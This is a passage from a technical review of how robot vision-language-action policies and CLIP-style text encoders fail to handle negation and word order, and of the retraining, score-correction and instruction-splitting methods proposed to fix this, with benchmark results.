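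Li and colleagues recorded only whether each run succeeded or failed, not how many failures came from violating the exclusion. Some may have been dropped objects or arms that never reached anything. In all ten example runs they show, five in simulation and five on a real arm, π0.5 violates the exclusion.

π0's higher score comes mainly from the attribute scenarios, where it succeeded on 44% of the negated instructions. In one of the two, it scored 52% on affirmative and negated instructions alike. It may have understood that exclusion, or it may have preferred the object that happened to be allowed. On excluded destinations, all three policies scored 0%.

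The improvement after training on negated sentences is a narrow result, because NegaBench has only 13 of them and the policies were trained and tested on the same ones. A policy could have learned what to do for each sentence without learning what "not" means. Something like this happened with Hill and colleagues' agent, which learned English from scratch. It mastered negation for six objects, but in most tests with new objects it went to the forbidden one.

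Some pairs of sentences do make memorising harder. The robot may place the fries when the instruction excludes the chips, but not when it excludes the fries, so it can't choose correctly from the word "except" alone. Other scenarios are easier than labelled. In the dumbbell example, the red dumbbell is also the biggest, so a robot that followed only one of the two exclusions would still choose correctly.

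### Why the two benchmarks disagree

π0 is in both benchmarks, and its result is mild in INT-ACT and terrible in NegaBench. The main reason is probably how much each instruction leaves the robot to work out. INT-ACT names the object to pick up, while NegaBench often names only the thing to avoid and a general category, such as "drink".

The encoder that only adds up word vectors gives "carrot, not sponge" a similarity of 0.58 to both a carrot and a sponge, so the two objects tie. If the robot practised moving carrots more often than sponges in training, that could easily break the tie in the carrot's favour. But for "drink, not red", the same encoder ranks the forbidden red drink first, just as it ranked the blue block first for "block, not blue".

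INT-ACT's 5 cm rule is also more lenient than NegaBench's scoring. A robot passes the 5 cm rule if its gripper comes near the right object at some point, while NegaBench requires it to finish the task without a violation.

Training may matter too. NegaBench's policies were trained on a small set of affirmative instructions, and a policy can tell a few dozen sentences apart without analysing them. It may respond to a new sentence as it would to the most similar one from training. "Pick up the drink that is not red" differs only by the word "not" from a training instruction to pick up the red drink.

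If so, part of the effect in NegaBench comes from unfamiliar wording. A control with new affirmative wordings, such as "the green beverage", would help separate this from the effect of negation, but Li and colleagues don't report one. Unfamiliar wording alone can lower performance. In INT-ACT, SpatialVLA reached the right object in 52% of trials when the instructions used less common verbs, down from 100% with the original wording. Negation probably still accounts for much of the loss in NegaBench, because a robot that only had trouble with unfamiliar wording should sometimes choose the allowed object by chance.

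### Does the language model inside understand "not"?

A VLA's language model might interpret exclusions correctly at first and lose that ability when it is trained to control a robot. Fang and colleagues suspect that robot training weakens language understanding in general. They questioned PaliGemma, the pretrained model inside π0, before any robot training. It handled descriptions of appearance and common-sense questions fairly well, including a case in which π0 often moved the wrong object. Those questions weren't about negation, so they don't show how well PaliGemma interprets "not".

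Li and colleagues tested APT, a VLA trained in two stages to preserve more of the pretrained model's knowledge. It scored 75% on affirmative instructions and 8% on negated ones. Li and colleagues conclude that preserving this knowledge isn't enough to solve the problem. APT's design also differs from the other policies in other ways, but its low score on negated instructions strongly supports their conclusion.

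In a system called Qwen-π0.5, a separate chat model with 2 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL, uses an overhead view of the scene to rewrite the instruction as an affirmative command. The π0.5 policy trained on affirmative instructions then carries out that command. Neither model was trained on negated instructions for robots.

| What the instruction excludes | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions |
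|---|---|---|
| An object | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| An attribute | 84.3% | 94.0% |
| One end of a comparison | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| A destination | 93.5% | 60.5% |
| Several things | 73.9% | 46.5% |
| Average | 71.6% | 55.7% |

Rewriting raised success on negated instructions from 2.6% to 55.7%, but lowered success on affirmative ones from 92.8% to 71.6%. Li and colleagues print some of the rewrites, which help to explain both changes. The drink that is not red became "the green drink", which is what π0.5 needs. But "any food except the chips" became "any food", and Qwen left the instruction about the red and biggest dumbbell unchanged. For the tomato that must not go into the box, Qwen wrote an instruction to put it on the table, which respects the exclusion but doesn't use the plate from π0.5's training.

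Li and colleagues judge that rewriting is not an effective solution in this setting. That seems fair, but their result is weak evidence about rewriting in general. The chat model was small and had no additional training for the job. It also rewrote every instruction, including affirmative ones that π0.5 could already follow, and did so again each time the policy needed a new batch of movements. A system that rewrote only negated instructions could avoid most of the damage to performance on affirmative ones.

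### How the instruction reaches the arm

To find out how language influences a VLA's movements, Li and colleagues gave a policy the same scene with two different instructions, one for the allowed action and one for the excluded action. They measured how far apart the resulting movements were, then blocked part of the network's attention and measured again:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{\text{difference between the movements with blocking}}{\text{difference between the movements without blocking}}$$

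A value of 1 means that blocking changed nothing, and 0 means that the policy could no longer tell the instructions apart.

Stopping the action expert from reading the text tokens left the separation near 1 in the deeper layers, but stopping the image tokens from taking in information from the text tokens reduced it to nearly 0. The instruction therefore acts mainly through the image tokens. The language model changes the tokens for the relevant parts of the scene, and the action expert responds to those changes.

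Li and colleagues also compared the image tokens under the two instructions, layer by layer. The tokens hardly differed in the early layers. In the middle layers they differed mostly on the relevant objects, and in the deep layers the differences spread to the background.

The blocking test shows where the content of an instruction takes effect. It can't show where "not" gets lost, because both instructions in each test were affirmative. For example, one asked for the green drink and the other for the red.

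### Repairing the policy without new demonstrations

Li and colleagues used this finding to design NegaAlign, which adds a few small layers to an already trained policy and trains only those layers. The method needs no demonstrations of negated instructions.

For each negated instruction, a person first writes at least one affirmative instruction that satisfies it and one that it excludes. If the negated instruction asks for the drink that is not red, the affirmative ones ask for the green drink and the red drink. Training then runs the policy with each of the three instructions on a camera frame from an existing demonstration of the green-drink instruction.

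Each added layer compresses the instruction into 256 numbers. It treats 224 of them as the content **c** and the other 32 as the polarity, meaning whether the sentence is negated. A small network predicts from **c** what the content of the satisfying instruction would be, written **r**. A gate g between 0 and 1, computed from the polarity, decides how much of the correction to apply. The vector of each instruction token t then changes as follows:

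$$\mathbf h_t\leftarrow\mathbf h_t+g\,W\big(\mathbf u_t\odot(\mathbf r-\mathbf c)\big)$$

W is a learned matrix, and $\mathbf u_t$ adjusts the correction for each token. With this correction, the shift caused by "not" depends on the rest of the sentence, so "not red" and "not green" can move in different directions. In the encoder that only adds, "not" shifts every sentence by the same amount, which can't work for all exclusions.

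Training has three aims:

- The predicted content **r** should match the content of the satisfying instruction.
- The gate should be close to 1 for negated instructions and 0 for affirmative ones.
- The image tokens under the negated instruction should match those that the frozen policy produces for the satisfying one. This counts most in the parts of the picture where the satisfying and excluded instructions produce the most different tokens.

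Without the third aim, which involves the image tokens, π0.5 succeeded on only 21% of negated instructions, as one would expect if language acts mainly through the picture. The gate preserves performance on affirmative instructions. When Li and colleagues replaced the new layers with ungated ones, success on affirmative instructions fell to 41%, while success on negated ones stayed at 87%.

The full version of NegaAlign raised π0.5's score on negated instructions to 88.45%, almost the same as training on negated demonstrations, and kept its score on affirmative ones at 92.51%. It took 4.6 hours of training instead of 180. With NegaAlign, π0 reached 63.30% on negated instructions and GR00T reached 57.75%, both below their scores after training on negated demonstrations.

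Li and colleagues also tried π0.5 on a real arm, with 50 trials of each negated instruction.

| Instruction | Successes before | Successes with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| "Put a bowl into the microwave, except the stainless-steel bowl" | 0 | 48 |
| "Clear the table and put everything into the cabinet except the diamond" | 1 | 50 |
| "Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks" | 4 | 47 |
| "Put the meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them" | 9 | 40 |
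| "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife" | 17 | 37 |

Overall success rose from 12.4% to 88.8%, while success on affirmative instructions stayed at about 91%. The robot still handed over the knife when someone asked for it, so it had not just learned to avoid knives. But it failed in 13 of the 50 trials that excluded the knife, and the paper doesn't report how many of those failures involved handing over the knife.

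Whether the original policy left the diamond behind depended heavily on whether it had trained on the wording. It did so in 22 of 25 trials when the instruction ended with "leaving the diamond on the table", a sentence from its training, but in only 1 of 50 when the instruction used "except the diamond". The robot already had the skill and could respond to one way of expressing the exclusion.

An important limitation of NegaAlign's scores is that the method adapts a policy to a fixed list of negated instructions and is tested on the same list. A simple lookup table could handle that list by replacing each negated instruction with the satisfying instruction that somebody has already written for it. On the real arm, the original policy succeeded in 115 of 125 trials (92%) when given those satisfying instructions, slightly better than NegaAlign's 88.8%.

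The added layers would be worth having if they also worked for exclusions outside the list, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this. The layers might fail on such exclusions, because training always paired "not red" with the green drink and so didn't teach them what to do when the other drink is blue.

### What about swapped objects?

VLAs seem to do better with word order than with negation, though the evidence is limited. INT-ACT includes one task of putting a cube on a plate and another of putting a small plate on a green cube. Fang and colleagues included the second as an unusual combination of familiar objects, but it also tests whether a policy can tell from the instruction which object to move. A policy that ignored word order would tend to pick up the cube both times.

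| Policy | Grasped the cube when it should go on the plate | Grasped the plate when it should go on the cube | Moved the wrong object in the plate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, with BridgeV2 as its only robot data | 94% | 72% | 7% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 85% | 14% | 6% |
| Magma | 83% | 35% | 3% |
| SpatialVLA | 58% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. When they were supposed to pick up the plate, all four policies rarely moved the cube, and their grippers came close to the plate in 79–100% of trials. They therefore failed to grasp the plate mostly because they lacked the skill, since a flat plate is harder to grip than a cube. Octo rarely reached the right object in either task, so its results don't show whether it uses word order.

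Besides word order, the words "small" and "green" or a difference between the two scenes could have helped the policies tell the tasks apart in this test. A stricter test would use the same scene and the same words for both instructions.

Still, the training data may explain why VLAs would learn this use of word order without learning "not". Robot datasets contain many short commands of the form "put X on Y", in which the object to grasp comes first. A policy that mixes up X and Y makes errors on those demonstrations, but ignoring "not" causes no errors if the word never appears in the data.

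Neither benchmark scrambles the words of an instruction. A robot that did equally well with scrambled words might be good at guessing the intended meaning, or it might hardly use the instruction at all. The second is a real possibility for VLAs, because Li and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which such policies carried out actions that looked plausible in the scene even though the instruction contradicted them.

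## Can the encoder be retrained or corrected?

Retraining can teach a CLIP-style encoder to use word order and negation in the kinds of captions it trains on, but the gains often don't carry over to other kinds. ConCLIP, for example, scores 99.7% on one negation benchmark but does worse than the original CLIP on another. A retrained encoder can still be useful inside a larger system. Researchers put NegationCLIP's text encoder into image generators and, without retraining the generators, made them better at leaving out what the prompt excluded.

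### Training on swapped words

To make NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO captions and added hard negatives, which are wrong captions made from the right ones by a small change. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, so "a dog chasing a cat" becomes "a cat chasing a dog". A batch of N pictures then has N true captions and N swapped ones. Write $s^-_{ij}$ for the similarity of picture i and the swapped version of caption j. The loss becomes

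$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{s^-_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Only the second sum in the left-hand denominator is new. To lower the loss, the model must score each true caption above its swapped version, a comparison that ordinary batches almost never contain. For every picture, the batch also includes one of the three pictures most similar to it, so some of the other captions describe similar scenes.

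Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained CLIP on COCO with hard negatives, and five passes through the data on a single graphics card were enough. As a control, they also retrained CLIP on COCO without the hard negatives.

| Test | CLIP | Retrained without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| ARO, order (COCO) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
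| ARO, order (Flickr30k) | 59% | 50% | 91% |

The hard negatives clearly matter, since the control improved little on relations and attributes and got worse on order. But the average for relations combines widely different scores. NegCLIP stayed at chance on left and right, and with every picture weighted equally, it scored about 55% on spatial relations, compared with about 50% for CLIP.

NegCLIP got worse at some relations. Accuracy on "in front of" rose from 54% to 75%, but accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. Accuracy on "on" rose from 52% to 86%, while "under" fell from 64% to 43%. NegCLIP may have learned which object people usually mention first. If it scores captions that begin with the man higher, for instance, it gets "the man is in front of the building" right and "the building is behind the man" wrong. The control showed the same split between "in front of" and "behind",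 so the bias probably comes from COCO's captions and not from the swapping.

NegCLIP also reached 99% on "wearing", where the wrong caption describes a shirt wearing a man. Hsieh and colleagues found that text-only models can reject captions like that without the image. This retraining would do very little for a robot asked for the block left of the bowl.

### When a harmless rewording counts as an error

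In training with hard negatives, all the slightly altered captions are wrong, so the model could learn to give any altered caption a lower score, even one that keeps the meaning. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tests this with hard positives, which are altered captions that still fit the picture. For "the block left of the bowl", a hard positive might be "the block to the left of the bowl".

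The test set has 112,382 hard negatives and hard positives, and people score 99% on it. Including the hard positives lowered CLIP's performance by 12.9%, and lowered the performance of versions trained on hard negatives by as much as 38.7%. Some of the improvement on earlier benchmarks therefore probably came from greater sensitivity to any change in wording rather than better understanding of grammar.

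This matters for robots because people often phrase the same request differently. A robot that matches phrases to objects might accept one wording and reject another for the same block.

The objection is to training on hard negatives alone. The same researchers built a training set of 1,775,259 image-text pairs that includes both hard negatives and hard positives. Training on it improved results on the existing benchmarks and on hard positives.

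### False negations and true ones

A negated caption is false if the object it negates is in the picture, and true if that object is missing. ConCLIP (2024, also written CoN-CLIP) was trained mainly on false ones. Its training data, CC-Neg, pairs each of 188,000 pictures with a true caption and a false one that negates an object in the picture. Training pushes the image vector away from the false caption's vector.

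ConCLIP scores 99.7% on held-out examples from CC-Neg, compared with 65.7% for CLIP. But every negated caption in CC-Neg is false, so a model can score well by rejecting them all, and ConCLIP seems to have learned to do something like that. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted its text vectors, the negated captions had collapsed towards a single point, whichever object they negated. A robot that took its goals from these vectors would then get almost the same goal from "not the knife" as from "not the spoon".

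Park and colleagues trained NegationCLIP on true negations instead. They generated 229,000 captions in two ways:

- For 147,000 of them, a language model read a COCO caption and named an object likely to be in such a scene. A second model, which can process images, checked that the object was absent, and the language model then added its absence to the caption.
- The other 82,000 came from a collection of questions about pictures. Where the answer to a question was "no", the language model worked that fact into the caption. This added negated actions and attributes, such as "not swimming".

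They then trained only CLIP's text encoder, using the ordinary contrastive loss and no hard negatives. The smallest model's score rose from 71.0% to 80.2% on VALSE, which tests whether an object is present, and from 57.7% to 64.1% on NegRefCOCOg, their test of negated phrases from RefCOCOg.

Retraining on the original captions for the same pictures produced part of the second gain. CLIP got 254 of the 440 phrases right, a version retrained on the original captions got 266, and NegationCLIP got 282, so the negated captions account for 16 of the 28 extra correct answers. On VALSE they account for the whole gain, because retraining on the original captions lowered the score to 68.4%.

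The first method also worked less well when Park and colleagues used random absent objects instead of likely ones, scoring 73.8% on VALSE rather than 80.2%. A caption saying that a kitchen contains no giraffe would be true of nearly every kitchen picture, so training on it does little to teach the encoder what "no" means.

### Training on both kinds

*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) trains on both false and true negations. For false ones, it uses a loss like NegCLIP's, but with negated captions instead of captions with swapped words, and adds a term that compares each true caption directly with its negated version. For true ones, it pulls both the original and the negated caption towards the picture.

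Xu trained only the text encoder's final projection and the first six of its 12 layers. When trained one at a time, the early layers learned negation better than the later ones. This fits the causal tracing by Quantmeyer and colleagues, in which the effect of "no" began to spread to other positions at layer 4.

| Model (smallest version) | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
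| ConCLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

ConCLIP and NegationCLIP each improved on the kind of negation it was trained on and hardly at all on the other. Omni-NegCLIP did well on both, which is good evidence that one text encoder can learn both. Xu reports improvements of up to 52.65% relative to CLIP's score, or about 34 percentage points at most.

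The evidence for training only the early layers is weaker. Training all 12 layers gave 63.2% on NegRefCOCOg, which is only six fewer correct answers out of 440 than training the early layers alone. Omni-NegCLIP's lead over NegationCLIP is only three answers. Xu also compared training settings on this same benchmark and describes no separate data for choosing them, so the final score may be slightly too high.

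One part of the loss penalises the encoder when a caption and a negated version that is also true of the picture have similar vectors, which could worsen the problem with harmless rewordings. For example, training pushes "a kitchen" and "a kitchen with no person" apart, even though both can describe the same picture. The penalty does help on NegRefCOCOg, where the score fell to 61.8% without it. Xu reports no test with paraphrases.

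### Correcting the score and leaving CLIP alone

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, avoid retraining CLIP. Their system, CLIPGlasses, adds two small networks to a frozen CLIP model. One, called Lens, takes features from the text encoder and predicts a vector $\mathbf t_{\text{neg}}$ for the thing the sentence excludes, such as the dog in "no dog". During training, its target is CLIP's own vector for a plain sentence saying that the image shows that object. The other, called Frame, uses the text and the image to choose a number λ between 0 and 1. With s for CLIP's ordinary similarity score, the new score is

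$$S(\mathbf i,\mathbf t)=s(\mathbf i,\mathbf t)-\lambda\,\max\big(s(\mathbf i,\mathbf t_{\text{neg}}),\,0\big)$$

A small classifier decides whether the sentence contains a negation. If it finds none, CLIP's score stays as it was.

The encoder that only adds up word vectors shows why this can work. It gave "block, not blue" a similarity of 0.82 to the blue block and 0.41 to the red one. Suppose Lens correctly returns the vector for "blue", which has a similarity of 0.71 to the blue block and 0 to the red one. The scores become

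$$\text{blue block: }0.82-0.71\lambda,\qquad\text{red block: }0.41$$

The red block scores highest whenever λ is above about 0.58. The correction differs from sentence to sentence, unlike a fixed shift for "not", but it still depends on Lens identifying the right thing to exclude.

CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on CC-Neg. Without λ, its accuracy fell to 63.7%, about the same as plain CLIP. λ also varied with how firmly a sentence denied something, and was highest for "no" and lowest for "may not be".

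CLIPGlasses suits a robot that uses similarity scores to pick objects or compute its reward. It is less useful for a policy that takes the text vector as input, because it corrects the score and leaves the text vector unchanged. Frame also needs both the text and the image, so a robot comparing one phrase with thousands of regions would have to run it for each region.

### Do the gains carry over to NegBench?

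On NegBench's multiple-choice questions, neither NegCLIP nor ConCLIP beat the original CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues report 28.6% accuracy for NegCLIP and 39.2% for CLIP on the COCO questions. NegCLIP's training had made it sensitive to swapped words, but its vectors for affirmative and negated captions still overlapped. ConCLIP's vectors did separate the two, but its vectors for different negated captions were so similar that they carried too little information about which object was missing.

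CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% on these questions, and ConCLIP scored 25.7% in the same tests. Xiao and colleagues give no score for the original CLIP, and published scores for it vary widely, so it is unclear whether CLIPGlasses improves on it. They also report 10.2% for NegCLIP, far below the 28.6% that Alhamoud and colleagues found. Such differences make comparisons between papers unreliable on this benchmark.

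Alhamoud and colleagues got larger gains by building their own training data from about 10 million captioned web pictures. A language model listed the objects in each caption and others that might be in the picture, and an object detector checked which were present. They then made about 30 million captions that mention missing objects, and another 40 million for multiple-choice questions, with one right caption and three hard negatives per picture.

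The researchers trained the model on the captions with CLIP's ordinary loss. For the questions, they added a loss that rewards the model for scoring the right caption highest of the four. The table shows results on COCO, with retrieval again scored on the top five pictures.

| CLIP trained further on | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
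| Nothing | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

About two-thirds of the improvement in negated retrieval came from the original captions, which contain hardly any negation. On multiple choice, NegCLIP gained more from the full data than CLIP did, rising from 28.6% to 56.2%.

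A score of 56% on questions with four options is still poor for a robot that has to leave something alone. It may also overstate what the models learned, because the training and test questions have the same format and the same language model helped write both. But some of the ability extends beyond that format, since a CLIP model trained on the negated captions also beat the original on Sammani and colleagues' 900 simple queries.

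The last row of the table also shows that the two aims conflict. Adding the questions raised the multiple-choice score by 7 points but lowered retrieval by 4 to 6 points. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained on the questions alone, the multiple-choice score rose further, to 59.4%.

### Losses on ordinary recognition

Most of these repairs do little harm to ordinary recognition. NegCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 72%, but the control also lost one point. NegationCLIP lost about one point with the smallest CLIP model and gained half a point with a larger one. CLIP-bnl, an earlier model trained on negation for video search, fell the most in Park and colleagues' comparison, from 62.0% to 53.3%.

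The evidence on ConCLIP conflicts. Park and colleagues found that it gained one point on ImageNet, while Xiao and colleagues found that it lost almost three. The two teams also report different scores for the original CLIP, 62.0% and 53.9%, so they must have used different models or test settings. CLIPGlasses lost about half a point. A small loss is expected because it is meant to leave sentences without a negation unchanged.

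Several repaired models became much better at finding COCO pictures from captions. For NegCLIP and NegationCLIP, this is weak evidence of a generally better encoder, because both had trained on COCO and NegCLIP's control improved just as much.

### Moving a repaired encoder into another system

None of the papers on NegCLIP, NegationCLIP, Omni-NegCLIP and CLIPGlasses reports a test in a robot or agent. The nearest case is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which, like a policy, is a trained network that takes its instructions from CLIP's text encoder.

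Park and colleagues replaced that encoder with NegationCLIP's and changed nothing else. They wrote 107 prompts with ChatGPT, such as "a dog not running", and generated five images for each. An image passed only if a model that answers questions about images confirmed that the subject was there and the excluded thing was absent.

| Generator | Original encoder | ConCLIP's encoder | NegationCLIP's encoder |
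|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.5% | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 30.8% | | 42.1% |

More than half of the images still failed, but the gain is large given that the rest of the system had never been used with the replacement encoder. On ordinary prompts, a standard measure of how well images match their text stayed about the same for the older generator (0.786 before, 0.790 after) but fell from 0.849 to 0.802 for the newer one. Park and colleagues had replaced both of the newer generator's text encoders, and they suggest that further training of the generator might repair the loss.

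They also tried the encoder in CLIPSeg, a network that marks the region of a picture matching a phrase, which is close to what a robot does when it looks for its target. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the marked region overlaps the correct one. On phrases with a negation it rose only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.288, and on ordinary phrases it hardly changed. With ConCLIP's encoder, the score on negated phrases fell to 0.123. Park and colleagues blame poorly matched pictures in ConCLIP's training data. ConCLIP's collapsed vectors would also explain the drop, since CLIPSeg can't find the right region if the phrase's vector no longer identifies the object.

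NegationCLIP's encoder probably transfers well because its training changed little. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the new text vectors had to fit the original image vectors, and the training steps were very small.

A robot that picks objects by similarity could probably adopt such an encoder just as easily. Its stored image features would remain valid, though any fixed threshold might need resetting. For an agent trained with a similarity reward, a new encoder changes the reward, but the agent keeps its old behaviour until it trains again.

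A policy trained on the text vectors themselves is the hardest case. Let π(o, **g**) be its action for observation o and goal vector **g**, and suppose the new encoder moves the vector for the same instruction by **δ**. For a small shift, the action becomes approximately

$$\pi(o,\mathbf g+\boldsymbol\delta)\approx\pi(o,\mathbf g)+J\boldsymbol\delta$$

where the matrix J describes how strongly the action responds to each direction of change in the goal. Training set J using the old vectors. Suppose the old vectors for two instructions were only 0.2 apart. A new encoder that moved one of them by 0.2 towards the other would make the policy carry out the other instruction. So a policy that has learned to use fine distinctions may be especially sensitive to a change of encoder.

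Developers can retrain the policy on its old demonstrations with the new vectors, which takes computing time but no new data. That should restore its ability to follow ordinary instructions, but it won't learn to follow "not" unless some of the demonstrations have negated instructions. Without those, it would follow a negated instruction only if the instruction's new vector happened to be close to a familiar one, as "the block that is not blue" might be to "the red block".

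## Can the instruction be taken apart before the encoder sees it?

Software can split an instruction into short noun phrases, so that the encoder only has to recognise objects and ordinary code handles the grammar. In one placement system, splitting raised success from 79.25% to 97.75% on familiar wordings and from 15.5% to 77.1% on new ones. But most of the evidence concerns spatial relations. The papers on three systems that split instructions for CLIP describe no rule for "not", and without one the splitting step can lose the word as completely as CLIP does.

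### Leaving "except" to the code

Take the instruction "put every block except the one left of the bowl in the box". Suppose the table holds, from left to right, a red block, a bowl, a blue block, a green block and an open box. A parser (a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure) or a language model first finds the noun phrases "block", "bowl" and "box". CLIP encodes each one separately and compares it with a crop of every object. Let s(i, block) be the similarity between object i and "block", θ a cutoff, and $x_i$ the object's horizontal position. The code then computes three sets:

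$$B=\{i: s(i,\text{block})>\theta\},\qquad E=\{i\in B: x_i<x_{\text{bowl}}\},\qquad T=B\setminus E$$

B contains all three blocks and E only the red one, which leaves the blue and green blocks in T. The robot moves those two into whatever best matches "box" and then stops.

CLIP never receives "every", "except" or "left". F3RM's negative queries exclude objects in a similar way, but there a person has to name the objects, whereas here the parser would name them. The robot still depends on CLIP to recognise things, so if the box scores above the cutoff for "block", the robot will try to pick up the box.

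In *CompCPZ*, Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of exclusion on a simulated arm, using an object detector instead of CLIP. Their system turns each simple phrase, such as "near the cube", into a region of space. "And" keeps the overlap of two regions, "or" joins them, and "not" keeps everything outside a region. When told to go near the cube or the peg but not the goal, the arm reached a correct spot in all 200 trials. A version without the "not" step failed in only 14.75% of trials on the two negated instructions, so ignoring the exclusion usually did no harm. The test therefore shows that the code works, but gives weaker evidence of how much it helps.

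The choice of detector mattered more. The system reached a correct region 20% of the time with a general-purpose detector and 100% of the time with one trained on 200 artificial pictures of similar scenes.

### ReCLIP's spatial rules

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to finding the object in a picture that a phrase describes. They first tested whether CLIP could handle spatial relations by itself, using artificial scenes of coloured shapes. Six versions of CLIP chose between a caption such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with "right" in place of "left". In a second test, they chose between two pictures for one caption. The control captions only listed objects, and the wrong caption named one that wasn't in the picture.

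| What CLIP chose | Spatial relations | Objects only |
|---|---|---|
| The right caption | 43–53% | 90–96% |
| The right picture | 49–52% | 94–97% |

Guessing would score 50%. Each test had fewer than 300 examples, so none of the spatial scores is clearly above chance.

ReCLIP uses CLIP for the objects and rules for the relations between them. For each candidate object, it uses CLIP to score two images, a crop of the object and the whole scene with everything else blurred, and adds the scores. It identifies relations by using a parser to find the noun phrases and then looking for keywords in the grammatical path that connects them.

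| Relation | Rule | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Compare the horizontal positions of the two boxes' centres | "left", "west", "right", "east" |
| Above, below | Compare their vertical positions | "above", "behind", "under", "front" |
| Bigger, smaller | Compare the areas of the boxes | "larger", "closer", "tinier", "further" |
| Inside | Measure how much of the first box overlaps the second | "inside", "within", "contained" |

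To combine the scores, let p(i) be the probability that object i matches the main noun phrase and q(j) the probability that object j matches the other one. Let r(i, j) be 1 if the relation holds between them and 0 if not ("inside" can take values in between). The probability that the whole phrase refers to object i is then

$$\pi(i)\;\propto\;p(i)\sum_j r(i,j)\,q(j)$$

With made-up probabilities for a red block, a bowl and a blue block, again from left to right, the formula gives:

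| Object | "block" | "bowl" | "the block left of the bowl" | "the bowl left of the block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red block | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Bowl | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Blue block | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The two phrases contain the same words, and the formula uses the same CLIP scores for both, but it picks the red block for one and the bowl for the other. For "leftmost dog", ReCLIP uses "dog" as both noun phrases and looks for the dog to the left of the others. Finally, ReCLIP multiplies the result by CLIP's probabilities for the complete phrase. If the phrase contains none of the keywords, it uses those probabilities alone.

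The rules improved accuracy on real photographs, but not by much:

| Test set | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg, test | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| RefCOCO, validation | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| RefCOCO, test B | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| RefGTA, test, with correct boxes supplied | 72.6% | 70.8% |

These averages include phrases with no spatial relation, so they understate the effect on phrases that have one. RefCOCO+ avoids such relations by design, which explains its tiny gain. In RefGTA, which uses scenes from a video game, every phrase describes a person. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the rules lowered accuracy there because the second object in a phrase is often not a person and so wasn't among the candidates. ReCLIP was still far behind a model trained specifically for the task, which scored 81.6% on RefCOCOg.

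ReCLIP has no rule for negation. Given "the block that is not left of the bowl", it would probably find the keyword "left" and choose the red block, the one the phrase excludes. The formula could accommodate "not" by replacing the sum with one minus the sum:

$$\pi(i)\;\propto\;p(i)\Big(1-\sum_j r(i,j)\,q(j)\Big)$$

With the same made-up numbers, the blue block gets 0.79, the bowl 0.17 and the red block 0.04. The final multiplication would also have to be removed, because CLIP tends to score the excluded object higher when given the complete negated phrase.

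### Two robots that split their instructions

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric Inference for Language Conditioned Placement*, built a system that decides where a robot should place an object. GPT-3 turns the instruction into pairs of a reference object and a relation, such as "black sandal, left". CLIP, with small trainable layers added, finds the crop that best matches each pair. A hand-written rule then picks a free spot on the correct side of that object.

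The comparison version gave CLIP the whole sentence. Given the number of reference objects to look for, it selected that many of the best-matching crops. A trained network then predicted the directions from the sentence vector and those crops.

| Test in simulation | Split instruction | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording, one reference object | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Familiar wording, two reference objects | 96.8% | 63.2% |
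| Familiar wording, all scenes | 97.75% | 79.25% |
| Familiar wording, new objects | 87.25% | 56.3% |
| New wording | 77.1% | 15.5% |

The whole-sentence version did just as well with one reference object but much worse with two. We would expect this if the sentence vector doesn't clearly encode which relation belongs to which object. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to sentence length instead, and the results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

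The collapse on new wording must have another cause, because it also happened when the only reference was the table (25.6%, compared with 93.3% for split instructions). The likely cause there is that the trained network had learned a few fixed sentence patterns, while GPT-3 could translate new expressions into the nine relations that the rules cover. The comparison therefore shows the value of the whole system, including the hand-written rules, rather than of splitting alone.

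*Improving Generalization of Language-Conditioned Robot Manipulation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler split. A hand-designed text filter turns "put the brown blocks in a cyan bowl" into "a photo of the brown blocks" and "a photo of a cyan bowl". The robot uses the first phrase to choose what to pick up and the second to choose where to put it. Each vector describes one thing, so CLIP no longer has to record which colour goes with which object, or which object moves.

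On the *CLIPORT* task of putting blocks in bowls, with colours absent from training, this system scored 82.0 after one demonstration and 92.6 after 20, compared with 6.0 and 41.7 for *CLIPORT*. After training only in simulation, the system put balls in the right bowl on a real arm in 74% of trials, while *CLIPORT* succeeded in none, even after 30 real demonstrations.

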